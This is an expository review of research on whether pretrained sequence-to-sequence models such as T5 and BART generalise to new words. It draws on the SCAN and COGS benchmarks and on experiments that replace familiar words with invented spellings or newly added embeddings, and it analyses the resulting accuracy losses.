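# Compositional generalisation to rare and new words in pretrained language models

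## What is tested when a language model meets a new word?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of parts learned separately. Someone who first meets the word "hedgehog" in "The hedgehog saw the cat" will immediately understand "The cat saw the hedgehog", despite never having heard the word as an object. The first sentence is enough to show that "hedgehog" is a noun, and the listener has learned everything else they need, such as how English handles objects, from other words.

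Philosophers care about this ability because it may reveal how minds store language. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anybody who understands "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and took it as evidence that human thoughts have parts which rules can rearrange. A neural network starts with no such rules, so it must learn any systematicity it has. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) sort tests of systematicity on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity can handle new sentences only if every word is in a position it occupied in training. A learner with strong systematicity can also handle words in new positions, which the hedgehog example requires. Vegner and colleagues caution that these tests measure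 behaviour, and that a model can behave systematically by using a shortcut. This caution applies to every score below.

### The models

A language model works on tokens, the strings in its fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments or single characters, so a word missing from the vocabulary is split into several tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts. On the input side, this vector holds everything the model has learned about how the token differs from others.

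Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. T5, a Google model widely used in this field, learned by filling in gaps in text from web pages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of one task. A model "trained from scratch" skips pretraining and learns the task starting from random parameter values.

Most of the experiments use sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string into another. An encoder converts the input into vectors, and a decoder uses them to produce the output one token at a time. Training compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters of both the encoder and the decoder. Older sequence-to-sequence models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which carries a running summary from word to word. T5 instead uses the Transformer architecture, which lets every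 token draw directly on all the others.

### "Jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave these models SCAN, a small language of commands with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Their motivating example was that a person who learns what the invented verb "to dax" means can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice".

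In the experiment, "jump" stood in for "dax". The network was trained on "jump" by itself, in about a tenth of all training presentations, and on the full range of commands for the other verbs ("run twice", "walk opposite left and run twice"). It was then tested on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The best of the 180 network designs that Lake and Baroni tried got 1.2% of them right. When they split the same commands at random into training and test sets, the best design scored 99.8%.

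The network did much better in a companion experiment that withheld "turn left" instead, with a best score of 90.3%. Lake and Baroni point out that the action LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands ("walk left" is LTURN WALK), so the network had plenty of evidence about how that action combines with others. JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". The network had learned "jump" without learning that it is a verb like the others, and its internal vectors fit this account. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

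They also tested a truly invented word, "daxy", in English-to-French translation. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"), a network correctly translated only "he is daxy" out of eight simple variations. It translated all eight correctly for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training. The experiment is tiny, but it shows the same pattern outside the command language.

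Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020) lists this design, with its "held out primitives", among several ways to split data for such tests. Others withhold long examples or whole sentence patterns, but the one that matters for new vocabulary withholds a word.

### The COGS benchmark

SCAN has no subjects, objects or passive voice. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applies the held-out-word test to language much closer to English. Its task is semantic parsing, in which the model reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formal notation for who did what to whom. Here is a training item.

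Sentence: A hedgehog ate the cake.

`*cake(x4) ; hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 the eating and x4 the cake. The hedgehog is the agent, which does the eating, and the cake is the theme, which gets eaten. An asterisk marks a noun with "the", and these nouns go at the front. Names appear as they are, without a variable.

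That sentence is an exposure example, the single training example that introduces a controlled word. Every other training sentence leaves "hedgehog" out. At test time the model meets items like this one:

Sentence: Emma appreciated the hedgehog.

`*hedgehog(x3) ; appreciate.agent(x1, Emma) AND appreciate.theme(x1, x3)`

The training data contain hundreds of nouns in object position and examples of how "the" works, but never "hedgehog" as a theme. The article also changes in this pair, so the model must put the word after an asterisk for the first time. One of the Transformers that Kim and Linzen trained produced only an asterisk.

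Kim and Linzen wrote a probabilistic grammar over 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. It covers sentence types that make up 70–80% of English sentences in ordinary corpora. They generated 30,000 sentences from the grammar and set aside 3,000 for development and 3,000 for in-distribution testing. The in-distribution test sentences are of the same kinds as the training sentences and contain no controlled words. The training set has 24,155 items: the remaining 24,000 sentences, 140 dictionary-like entries that each pair a single noun or verb with its meaning, and 15 exposure examples. A separate generalisation set has 21,000 items, 1,000 for each of 21 types of generalisation.

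Of those 21 types, 18 test lexical generalisation, in which the model must handle a known word in a familiar structure where that word never appeared in training. Fifteen exposure examples are enough for the 18 types because the examples for "shark", "Paula" and "hippo" each cover two types. The controlled word may be a noun that changes its grammatical role, or one that appeared in training only in isolation, outside any sentence. It may also be a verb, such as "bless", which is active in training and passive in the test. In another type, a cobra helps a dog in the training example, and the test has "The cobra froze", where the cobra is the theme rather than the agent.

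The other three types test structural generalisation, where the structure itself is new. One moves a phrase like "on the plate" from the object to the subject. The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases 3 to 12 deep, after training that stopped at a depth of 2. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) also counts 18 lexical and 3 structural types, and describes a later benchmark, SLOG, which added 17 structural types because COGS had so few. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes lexical generalisation as "smart template filling", a much weaker test of language than recursion. That description is fair, because a learner who can sort a new word into the right category only has to drop it into a slot. The lexical types still test whether a model can do that sorting after one sentence.

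Allowing a model only one example of a new word is strict. Kim and Linzen defend this limit by citing studies in which people picked up a word's meaning from a single encounter in context. In the evidence they cite for verbs, though, the learners had more exposure. Children just under three used an invented verb in the passive after hearing it only in the active, but they had first been given eight distinct uses of the construction.

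Scoring is by exact match, so a model gets credit only if its output is identical to the reference, symbol for symbol. A Transformer that wrote everything correctly for "Paula packed" except the closing bracket was marked wrong. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, object that such scoring measures more than meaning, because COGS also marks an output wrong when its variables are consistently renamed, which leaves the meaning unchanged. They also found that the notation accounts for some of the apparent difficulty with new words in the lexical types. Each variable in the data files is written as three symbols, "x", an underscore and a number. When they deleted the two that carry no information, a Transformer's accuracy on names in object position that it had seen only in isolation during training rose from 62% to 81%.

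### The scores of 2020

Kim and Linzen trained three models from scratch, five times each: a Transformer, an ordinary LSTM, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. On the in-distribution test, the Transformer scored 96% and both LSTMs scored 99%. On the generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35%, the ordinary LSTM 32%, and the two-directional LSTM 16%. Runs of the same model differed only in their random starting point and the order of the examples, yet their scores varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points.

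The averages conceal an enormous spread, as a selection of types shows.

| Type | In training | In the generalisation set | Transformer | LSTM (one direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99% | 48% |
| Object to subject, common noun | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. | 87% | 51% |
| Agent to theme | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. | 69% | 56% |
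| Subject to object, common noun | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31% | 18% |
| Lone noun to subject | shark | A shark examined the child. | 17% | 3% |
| Lone name to object | Paula | The child helped Paula. | 0% | 0% |
| Structural: modifier moves to subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% | 0% |
| Structural: deeper clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0% | 0% |

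Every model scored at or near zero on all three structural types. The Transformer's average accuracy on the 18 lexical types was about 41%. Some of the differences have no obvious linguistic reason. For example, accuracy was lower for names than for common nouns, even though names are simpler to translate because they need no variable. Kim and Linzen suggest this may be because names were rarer in the data.

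When the LSTMs failed on the active-to-passive type, they nearly always got the structure right and the word wrong. For "A balloon was blessed", one produced a well-formed statement that a balloon was inflated. Of the 2,591 errors that the ordinary LSTM made on this type, only 7 had the wrong structure. The Transformers failed far less often on this type, but their errors tended to be malformed, with missing clauses, stray indices, or a noun in place of a verb.

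These figures have since been superseded. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised the score of a Transformer trained from scratch from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, including how the embeddings are scaled and when training stops. Kim and Linzen had stopped each run once performance on the development set ceased to improve, but Csordás and colleagues found that such performance typically does not reveal the differences that matter for generalisation. In Wu and colleagues' breakdown, the improved model scores 95% on the lexical types but still zero on the structural ones.

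That split explains a plateau in the published totals. A model that solved every lexical type and failed every structural one would score 18 out of 21, or 85.7%. The pretrained T5 scored about 83%, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports 81% to 84% for fine-tuned versions of two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Higher scores are possible, as *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system based on a formal grammar that scores 100% on all 18 lexical types and on two of the three structural ones. But a total in the low eighties usually means that a model has nearly solved the lexical types. It is less clear what success on those types shows about a pretrained model.

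### Why the word has to be invented

A network trained from scratch starts with random numbers for "hedgehog", so the word is no different from a made-up one, and the exposure example is the network's first encounter with it. For a pretrained model, the word has already appeared in the pretraining data.

Psychologists faced this problem earlier with children. Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, tested whether young children have a rule for English plurals or have only memorised the plurals they hear. A child may simply remember that the plural of "witch" is "witches", but can't have memorised "gutches", because "gutch" is a nonce word, meaning one that Berko made up for the test. Her most famous card showed a small bird-like creature with the text "This is a wug", followed by two of the creatures and a sentence for the child to finish, "There are two ...". Of the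 children she tested, aged four to seven, 91% said "wugs".

Shown two glasses, 91% of the children said "glasses". For "tass", which Berko had modelled on "glass", only 36% said "tasses", and most of the rest confidently said "two tass". Many of the children therefore knew the plural of "glass" without knowing the rule that produces it. A test using only real words would have credited nearly all the children with the rule.

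Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, apply the point to language models by imagining Berko's test with a slug in place of the wug. A child who answers "slugs" could be recalling the word from memory, so the answer doesn't show that the child can form the plural of a new word. They argue that testing a pretrained model on COGS has the same problem. T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of English web text, which almost certainly includes sentences with "hedgehog" as the object of verbs such as "saw", "liked" or "fed". If so, the model has met the word outside its single exposure example, and may have read it many times in the context that COGS withholds. Vegner and colleagues reach a similar view on theoretical grounds, arguing that nobody can establish strong systematicity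 in a model without knowing which positions its words occupied in the training sentences.

Invented words control for pretraining exposure only in tests of lexical generalisation. Kim and colleagues note that doing the same for structural generalisation would require finding and removing every sentence with, say, three nested prepositional phrases from the pretraining text, then training the model again.

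For a model, unlike a child, a word can be new in two ways. A new character string is an invented spelling such as "bahufowu", which the tokenizer breaks into pieces the model already knows, each with an embedding shaped by pretraining. A new embedding is the vector for a single token that the experimenter adds to the vocabulary after pretraining, so pretraining has not shaped it. Either kind of new word can replace "hedgehog" in both the sentence and the logical form. For example, the model must map "Emma liked the bahufowu" to `*bahufowu(x3) ; like.agent(x1, Emma) AND like.theme(x1, x3)`.

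## How much accuracy is lost when familiar words are replaced by new ones?

Replacing the controlled words with invented spellings lowers T5's accuracy on the COGS generalisation set by 14 to 19 percentage points, and replacing them with tokens that have new embeddings lowers it by 51 points or more. Both losses are measured from a score of 83%, which in 2021 had made pretraining seem an almost complete solution to lexical generalisation.

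### The score with ordinary words

Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on COGS. T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters, scored 83.3% on the generalisation set, while the same network trained from scratch scored 32.3%. Orhan trained every model until it converged on the training set, without early stopping or hyperparameter search, so the high score does not come from tuning on the generalisation set.

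On SCAN, pretraining made an even bigger difference to the test that withholds "jump". T5-base scored 93.6%, and the network without pretraining scored 0%. But on the companion test with "turn left", the pretrained model scored 55.2% and the one trained from scratch scored 67.6%.

Kim and colleagues reran T5-base on COGS with Orhan's code and again got 83.3% accuracy. They separated the lexical generalisation types from the structural ones and also reported scores for larger T5 models.

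| Model, fine-tuned on COGS with its original words | Whole generalisation set | 18 lexical types | 3 structural types |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base without pretraining | 43.9% | 51.1% | 0% |
| T5-base | 83.3% | 96.3% | 5.3% |
| T5-large | 83.2% | 97.1% | 0% |
| T5-xl | 71.1% | 82.9% | 0.1% |
| T5-xxl | 83.6% | 97.4% | 0.6% |

Using a larger model barely improved accuracy, with the largest, T5-xxl, beating T5-base by 0.3 points. The three larger models in the table also differ from T5-base in more than size, because they belong to a revised release of T5, version 1.1. The low score of T5-xl is probably a quirk of that run rather than an effect of size, since Orhan got 84.1% from a T5 of the same size, about 3 billion parameters. Orhan's best result, 84.6%, came from a multilingual T5 of about the same size.

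The totals between 83% and 85% lie just below 85.7%, the most a model can score if it fails every structural type. The near-zero structural scores are partly due to the notation. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) reports that T5-base scored 76% on the type that moves a modifier from object to subject in ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues' revised version of the benchmark.

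In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared the published sequence-to-sequence models on each generalisation type and, given lexical scores like these, called lexical generalisation "essentially a solved problem". They wanted the field to move on to structural generalisation, and complained that the many easy types overshadow the three hard ones in a single average.

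Weißenhorn and colleagues, however, set aside two lexical types, the ones that put a name such as "Paula" in object position, because models did worse on them than on the other 16. Orhan's model averaged 100% on the 16 but scored 84% and 86% on the two with names. Weißenhorn and colleagues also fine-tuned BART, another pretrained sequence-to-sequence model. When trained on an enlarged dataset with 100 exposure examples where standard COGS has one, BART averaged 99% on the 16 types but scored only 55% and 86% on the two with names. With the standard training set, its overall score was 77.5%, about five points lower than with the enlarged one.

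Pretraining helps much more with words like "hedgehog" than with deeper nesting. *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021), which also found T5-base nearly perfect on the lexical types, offers an intuitive explanation. Pretraining gives words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog", embeddings that reflect their shared grammatical roles, so a model can handle them in the same way. This explanation also suggests a weakness in the test. If T5 succeeds because "hedgehog" already has a good noun embedding, then it learned very little from the exposure example.

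### Two ways to make a word new

COGS gives the learner only one example of "hedgehog" and withholds the word from certain contexts. Kim and colleagues point out that T5's pretraining data already contained the word, which breaks both controls.

To restore both, they replaced each controlled word with its own substitute, in the sentences and in the logical forms. For example, a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object has these three versions.

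Original word: Noah saw the hedgehog.

`*hedgehog(x3) ; see.agent(x1, Noah) AND see.theme(x1, x3)`

New character string: Noah saw the bahufowu.

`*bahufowu(x3) ; see.agent(x1, Noah) AND see.theme(x1, x3)`

New embedding: Noah saw the w0.

`*w0(x3) ; see.agent(x1, Noah) AND see.theme(x1, x3)`

In the last version "w0" is only a label for a single new token, and the model never sees its letters.

Kim and colleagues made the character strings by drawing lower-case letters at random. The strings were either short (7 to 14 letters) or long (15 to 29), and either completely random or built from alternating consonants and vowels, which makes them look more like English words. They made a separate version of the dataset for each of the four combinations. Because a random string can appear on the web by chance, they also searched C4, the web text on which Google pretrained T5, and confirmed that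 it contains none of the strings they used.

New embeddings need no such search, since the tokens did not exist during pretraining. Their drawback is that the experimenter has to alter the model and choose the numbers with which each new vector starts. Kim and colleagues tried three options:

- random numbers, the default in the software they used;
- the average of all existing embeddings plus a little noise, a method that other work had recommended for keeping new vectors from straying too far from the old ones;
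- vectors left over in T5's embedding table, which no token had ever used.

They added 21 tokens, though only 15 words have exposure examples. The number is probably higher because most of the controlled verbs take two forms, such as "blessed" in the sentence and "bless" in the logical form, and each form needs its own token.

T5's tokenizer counts the space before a word as part of the token, so the same word is a different token at the start of a sentence than in the middle. If this version of the experiment is set up carelessly, the model's output loses a space or the tokenizer splits the new token, and exact-match scoring then marks an otherwise correct answer wrong. Kim and colleagues document which set-ups avoid this and checked that they give similar scores, so the very low figures below are unlikely to result from formatting errors.

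They fine-tuned T5-base on each modified dataset for 300,000 steps, about 398 passes through the training set, and repeated every run five times with different random seeds. Following Csordás and colleagues, they did not stop training early. They chose the learning rate using the development set and the exposure examples, never the generalisation set. By the end, the models reproduced every exposure example perfectly. This check is essential because nobody can expect a model to generalise from "A bahufowu ate the cake" if it never learned that sentence.

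### The results

| What stands in for the controlled words | Example | Whole generalisation set | Lexical types | In-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | hedgehog | 83.3% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Short random string | dvalcxw | 69.2% | 79.8% | 99.8% |
| Long alternating string | tayutenotipevobe | 69.0% | 79.5% | 99.8% |
| Long random string | rkijtgjqamjtwsmcbi | 68.1% | 78.6% | 99.8% |
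| Short alternating string | bahufowu | 64.2% | 74.0% | 99.8% |
| New embedding, random start | | 32.3% | 36.8% | 99.8% |
| New embedding, average start | | 6.0% | 7.0% | 99.9% |
| New embedding, unused vector | | 5.9% | 6.8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy in the in-distribution column, where the test sentences contain no controlled words, hardly changes. This suggests that the model learned to turn English sentences into logical forms about equally well every time, and that the loss comes from how it handled the replaced words.

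When new character strings replaced the original words, T5-base's accuracy on the lexical items fell from 96.3% to between 74% and 80%. It made five to seven times as many errors.

The kind of string made little difference. Long strings scored no worse than short ones, even though the model has to copy more fragments correctly and one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. Strings that resemble English words did not help either. Short strings of alternating consonants and vowels, like "bahufowu", had the lowest of the four scores, though they are the closest to the made-up words like "gorp" and "pilk" that psychologists use with children. Scores of individual runs had a standard deviation of about two points, so this difference of four or five points may be real, but nobody has explained it.

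New embeddings reduced accuracy far more. T5-base got 37% of the lexical items right with the best of the three starting points and 7% with the other two. These scores are lower than ignorance of English would predict, because T5-base without any pretraining got 51% right when it trained on the original words, whose vectors also started out random. About 97% of the model's answers on the lexical types contained at least one new token, so the failure isn't simply an inability to write them.

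Kim and colleagues conclude from the spread between the rows that T5-base did not learn, in fine-tuning, a rule that applies to words regardless of how they are represented. Under the kind of rule Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, any noun can fill any noun's place. A model with such a rule would treat "bahufowu", or w0, like "hedgehog" once it had learned that it was a noun, and the scores would be about the same in every row. Instead, they range from 6% to 83%, even though the exposure examples and test sentences differed only in the form of the controlled words and the model had learned all the exposure examples perfectly.

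The loss seems less serious in practice, because a deployed model usually receives an unknown word as a string of characters. Accuracy on words in that form was 64% to 69%, which was respectable for its time. A method that Conklin and colleagues designed in 2021 specifically to improve compositional generalisation scored 66.7% with the original words. The figures for new embeddings matter mainly to people who extend a model's vocabulary, for example by giving each new product or person its own token.

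### Why the lexical losses are larger than the published ones

Kim and colleagues state the losses in terms of the whole generalisation set, so that readers can compare them with earlier scores. The whole set includes the structural types, on which T5-base had almost nothing to lose. The 21 types count equally, so the overall score is a weighted average:

`overall = (18 × lexical + 3 × structural) / 21`

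With the original words, the overall score is (18 × 96.3 + 3 × 5.3) / 21 = 83.3. Because 18 of the 21 types (about 86%) are lexical, a 10-point fall in the lexical score lowers the overall score by only 8.6 points if the structural score stays the same.

The structural score stayed nearly constant in most of the experiments. Solving the equation for it gives between 5% and 6% for all four kinds of string and for randomly initialised new embeddings. For the other two kinds of new embedding it is about zero, but this lowers the overall score by less than one further point, so almost all of the loss is lexical.

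| Replacement | Loss on the whole set | Loss on the lexical types |
|---|---|---|
| New character strings, mildest case | 14.1 points | 16.5 points |
| New character strings, worst case | 19.1 points | 22.3 points |
| New embedding, random start | 51.0 points | 59.5 points |
| New embedding, average start | 77.3 points | 89.3 points |

The published losses, 14 to 19 points with strings and 51 with new embeddings, therefore understate the effect of replacing familiar words. They include types that could not show this effect, and the figure for new embeddings comes from the most successful of three starting points. The right-hand column better measures whether T5 can use a new noun or verb in a new position.

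### How much of the loss is due to missing exposure

Kim and colleagues call the gap an overestimation caused by uncontrolled exposure during pretraining. Replacing the words removes that exposure, but it also removes other things. "Bahufowu" is a strange sequence of fragments, and a model might make errors on it even in a position where it appeared in training. Kim and colleagues built a familiar-context test to separate the strangeness of the word from the novelty of its position, and found that both contribute to the gap.

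Another result in Orhan's study complicates this account. A German-to-French translation model, whose pretraining data contained no English, scored 83.4% after fine-tuning on COGS with its ordinary English words, level with T5-base. The same architecture trained from scratch scored 62.7%. By the arithmetic above, a total of 83.4% requires a lexical score of at least about 80%. If the model failed the structural types, as T5 mostly did, its lexical score was around 97%.

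This model can't have succeeded by remembering English sentences in which somebody saw a hedgehog. Orhan used the result to argue against Furrer and colleagues' 2020 suggestion that pretraining helps mainly by teaching models which words can substitute for one another. It counts equally against the simplest version of Kim and colleagues' objection, that T5 answers correctly because it has read the withheld combination before. Kim and colleagues replaced words only for T5, so we don't know whether the translation model would still have scored 83% with new words such as "bahufowu".

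The two studies are compatible if pretraining contributes something general that works across languages, and T5 also relies on what it knows about particular English words. On that reading, the 14 to 19 points lost measure how much T5-base depends on familiar words when it has them, but do not show that a model needs them to do well.

### The replication

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with new character strings on more models and tasks. More broadly, they wanted to know whether different benchmarks of compositional generalisation rank models similarly, and they suspected that pretraining exposure was one cause of differences.

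The study compared six models. T5 and BART were pretrained, and the other four were trained from scratch: a Transformer, a unidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, and Neural-BTG, which combines a grammar-based parser with a sequence-to-sequence network. These four serve as a control because every word is new to them, so replacing words should not change their scores. If their scores also fell, the invented words would be harder to process for reasons unrelated to earlier exposure.

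Besides COGS, they used the "turn left" test from SCAN and GeoQuery, a set of 880 human-written questions about US geography, each paired with a database query. They used two splits of GeoQuery. The random split serves as an in-distribution test, while the hard split makes the combinations of query parts in the test set as different as possible from those in training. In the table, the score with the original words comes before each arrow, and the scores with alternating strings and random strings come after it, in that order.

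| Model | COGS generalisation set | SCAN "turn left" | GeoQuery, random split | GeoQuery, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (pretrained) | 82.9 → 50.0, 48.0 | 70.3 → 20.0, 17.7 | 92.5 → 89.4, 88.8 | 54.1 → 43.3, 43.1 |
| BART (pretrained) | 78.6 → 44.5, 33.5 | 63.1 → 37.7, 23.9 | 89.2 → 84.2, 79.9 | 48.2 → 40.8, 41.4 |
| Transformer | 56.1 → 57.6, 56.6 | 64.8 → 60.4, 61.9 | 82.3 → 80.5, 82.7 | 37.9 → 37.5, 37.6 |
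| LSTM, one direction | 21.3 → 22.6, 22.3 | 61.1 → 69.4, 59.0 | 74.0 → 76.7, 77.1 | 35.8 → 35.9, 35.5 |
| LSTM, two directions | 14.8 → 10.1, 14.7 | 34.1 → 42.8, 43.5 | 78.9 → 78.9, 78.6 | 37.1 → 36.7, 37.7 |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8 → 0.0, 0.0 | 8.9 → 3.5, 2.4 | 79.0 → 69.0, 65.8 | 36.9 → 34.3, 35.3 |

Both pretrained models lost accuracy in every column. The Transformer's and the LSTMs' accuracy changed only by amounts that were small relative to the variation between runs. For example, the one-directional LSTM appeared to gain eight points on "turn left", but this is within the noise because the standard deviation across runs was at least 13 points. T5's drop of 50 points on the same test is well beyond that variation. Sun and colleagues conclude that their results confirm Kim and colleagues' finding, and the control makes their evidence more convincing than the original.

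The rule that replacement harms only pretrained models holds for the three ordinary networks but not for Neural-BTG, a hybrid trained from scratch. Its accuracy on the random split of GeoQuery fell from 79% to 69% and 66%. On COGS, its accuracy was already too low to show a meaningful drop, and it scored only 69% even on the in-distribution test.

Accuracy falls much less on GeoQuery than on the other two tasks. T5 loses 3 to 4 points on the random split and 11 on the hard one, as one would expect if unfamiliar words lower accuracy most when the model also has to combine them in new ways. BART fits this pattern less well, losing 5 to 9 points on the random split and about 7 on the hard one.

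Replacing the words can also change which model scores best. On COGS, T5 led the Transformer trained from scratch by 27 points with the original words but trailed it by 8 or 9 with invented ones. On "turn left", T5 fell from first place to below all three ordinary networks. It stayed ahead on GeoQuery, but on the hard split its lead over the Transformer shrank from 16 points to about 6.

Sun and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much the ranking of models changes between tests. It is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between COGS with its original words and COGS with invented ones was about 0.6, and for "turn left" it was below 0.3. Repeating the same test with different random seeds gave an average correlation of 0.76.

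In the replication, T5 lost 33 to 35 points on COGS, about twice the loss that Kim and colleagues had measured. If the whole loss fell on the lexical types, as it did in their study, T5 lost roughly 38 to 41 points on those types. A difference in training may explain the larger loss. Kim and colleagues needed 60,000 steps to train T5-base on the original words, but they used 300,000 for the modified datasets and made sure that the model had learned every exposure example. Sun and colleagues followed Orhan's recipe instead. If a shorter run left some of those examples unlearned, part of the extra loss would reflect unfinished learning rather than poor generalisation. The two groups also scored answers differently. Sun and colleagues ignored stray spaces, and if they had counted them as errors, their T5 would have scored zero on all of COGS.

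The finding that new words lower accuracy is therefore well supported, across two pretrained models, three tasks and two research groups, but the size of the loss is less certain. One notable gap is that Sun and colleagues give no scores for the versions of the "jump" test with invented words, though they list them among their datasets. On the "jump" test itself, T5 scored 95% in their runs and every other model scored below 1%.

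### Newer models

These results date from 2022 and 2023, and the models used are even older and tiny by present standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the replacement experiment by fine-tuning a more recent model. The newer COGS scores all come from tests with "hedgehog" and the other original words, so they have the same weakness as Orhan's 83%.

Fu and Liu, for example, report totals of 81% to 84% but give no separate figure for the lexical types. Under the weighting above, their lexical scores could be at most 95% to 98%, which is close to T5-base's score. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites earlier findings of nearly 90% on the lexical types and nearly 0% on the structural ones, also measured with the original words.

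Researchers have also tested current models by putting invented words in a prompt. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.4 and several open models this way. These tests involve no fine-tuning, so their results cannot be compared with the accuracy losses of T5 and BART.

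## Is the difficulty the rare word or the new context?

T5 could fail on "Noah saw the bahufowu" for two reasons. It may have trouble with "bahufowu" in any sentence, because the word appeared only once in training. Or it may handle the word as a subject, its role in training, and fail only when the word becomes an object. Only the second is strictly a failure of composition. Kim and colleagues built an extra test to distinguish the two, and the answer differs between invented spellings and new embeddings.

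### The familiar-context test

The standard COGS tests cannot settle the matter, because neither uses a controlled word in a familiar context. Kim and colleagues therefore added 12,000 sentences in which each controlled word appears in the kind of context where its exposure example showed it. This is the familiar-context test. For "hedgehog" the three kinds of sentence look like this:

- Exposure example: The hedgehog ate the cake.
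- Familiar-context test: The hedgehog ate the donut.
- Generalisation set: The girl saw the hedgehog.

The middle sentence is new to the model only because "donut" has replaced "cake", and "donut" is an ordinary training word. Getting it right requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale, while the last sentence requires strong systematicity. If a model has trouble only with words in new positions, it should do well on the familiar-context test and badly on the generalisation set, whereas a model that can't handle the word at all should do badly on both.

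The table gives T5-base's accuracy on the familiar-context test and on the 18 lexical types of the generalisation set. Its last two columns split the loss in accuracy relative to the original words into two parts.

| What stands in for the controlled words | Familiar contexts | New contexts | Loss in familiar contexts | Further loss in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 97.3% | 96.3% | | |
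| Long random string | 78.3% | 78.6% | 19.0 | −1.3 |
| Short random string | 75.0% | 79.8% | 22.3 | −5.8 |
| Long alternating string | 73.9% | 79.5% | 23.4 | −6.6 |
| Short alternating string | 69.9% | 74.0% | 27.4 | −5.1 |
| New embedding, random start | 79.3% | 36.8% | 18.0 | 41.5 |
| New embedding, average start | 37.9% | 7.0% | 59.4 | 29.9 |
| New embedding, unused vector | 40.4% | 6.8% | 56.9 | 32.6 |

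The subtraction works as follows:

`loss in familiar contexts = 97.3 − familiar score`

`further loss in new contexts = (familiar score − new score) − (97.3 − 96.3)`

In familiar contexts, new words with randomly initialised embeddings lose 97.3 − 79.3 = 18.0 points. The new context adds a loss of (79.3 − 36.8) − 1.0 = 41.5 points, after subtracting the one point that even the original words lose between the two tests. These words therefore lose 59.5 points in total on the lexical types, and the new context accounts for about 70% of that loss.

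With the other two starting points, subtraction attributes most of the loss to familiar contexts. But those models got only about 40% right there, which left much less accuracy to lose when the context changed, so a proportional comparison is fairer. The model keeps a little under half of its familiar-context accuracy in new contexts with a random start (36.8 out of 79.3), but less than a fifth with the other two. By either measure, a new context greatly reduces accuracy on words with new embeddings.

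All four kinds of invented spelling, however, score at least as well in new contexts as in familiar ones, so the whole drop in their scores already appears in the contexts seen in training.

### What follows for the claim about composition

Kim and colleagues conclude from their results with new embeddings that the difficulty of the word itself doesn't fully explain poor generalisation. They don't make the corresponding comparison for invented spellings. Their published tables suggest that the loss of 14 to 19 points with invented spellings is mainly due to the word being unfamiliar, so the evidence that T5 fails at composition itself comes from the new embeddings.

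If T5 handles "bahufowu" as well in a new position as in the old one, then the original score of 83% with "hedgehog" overestimates how well the model copes with unfamiliar words in general. The score doesn't show that the model moved "hedgehog" into object position by remembering sentences where the word was already an object.

This only partly defends the model, though. T5 had learned "The bahufowu ate the cake" perfectly and still got about a quarter of the familiar-context sentences wrong. This failure is simpler than the one COGS was designed to find, and in a way more surprising, because a person who understood the first sentence would hardly have trouble when "cake" was replaced with "donut".

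### The two tests use different sentences

It would be odd if a model really found new positions easier than familiar ones. The negative figures in the table, up to 6.6 points, are more likely to reflect the sentences. (Individual runs with strings varied by a standard deviation of one to five points, so part of the difference may also be chance.)

The contexts necessarily differ between the tests. The exposure example for "bless" is active, so its familiar-context sentences are active too, and its generalisation sentences are passive. "The crocodile blessed William" has two participants, so its logical form contains the verb twice, in `bless.agent` and `bless.theme`. The logical form of "A muffin was blessed" contains it only once, in `bless.theme`. When the verb is a string of random letters, each repetition is another chance to get a letter wrong. For "squeeze", which appears in the passive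 in training, the familiar-context sentences are the shorter ones.

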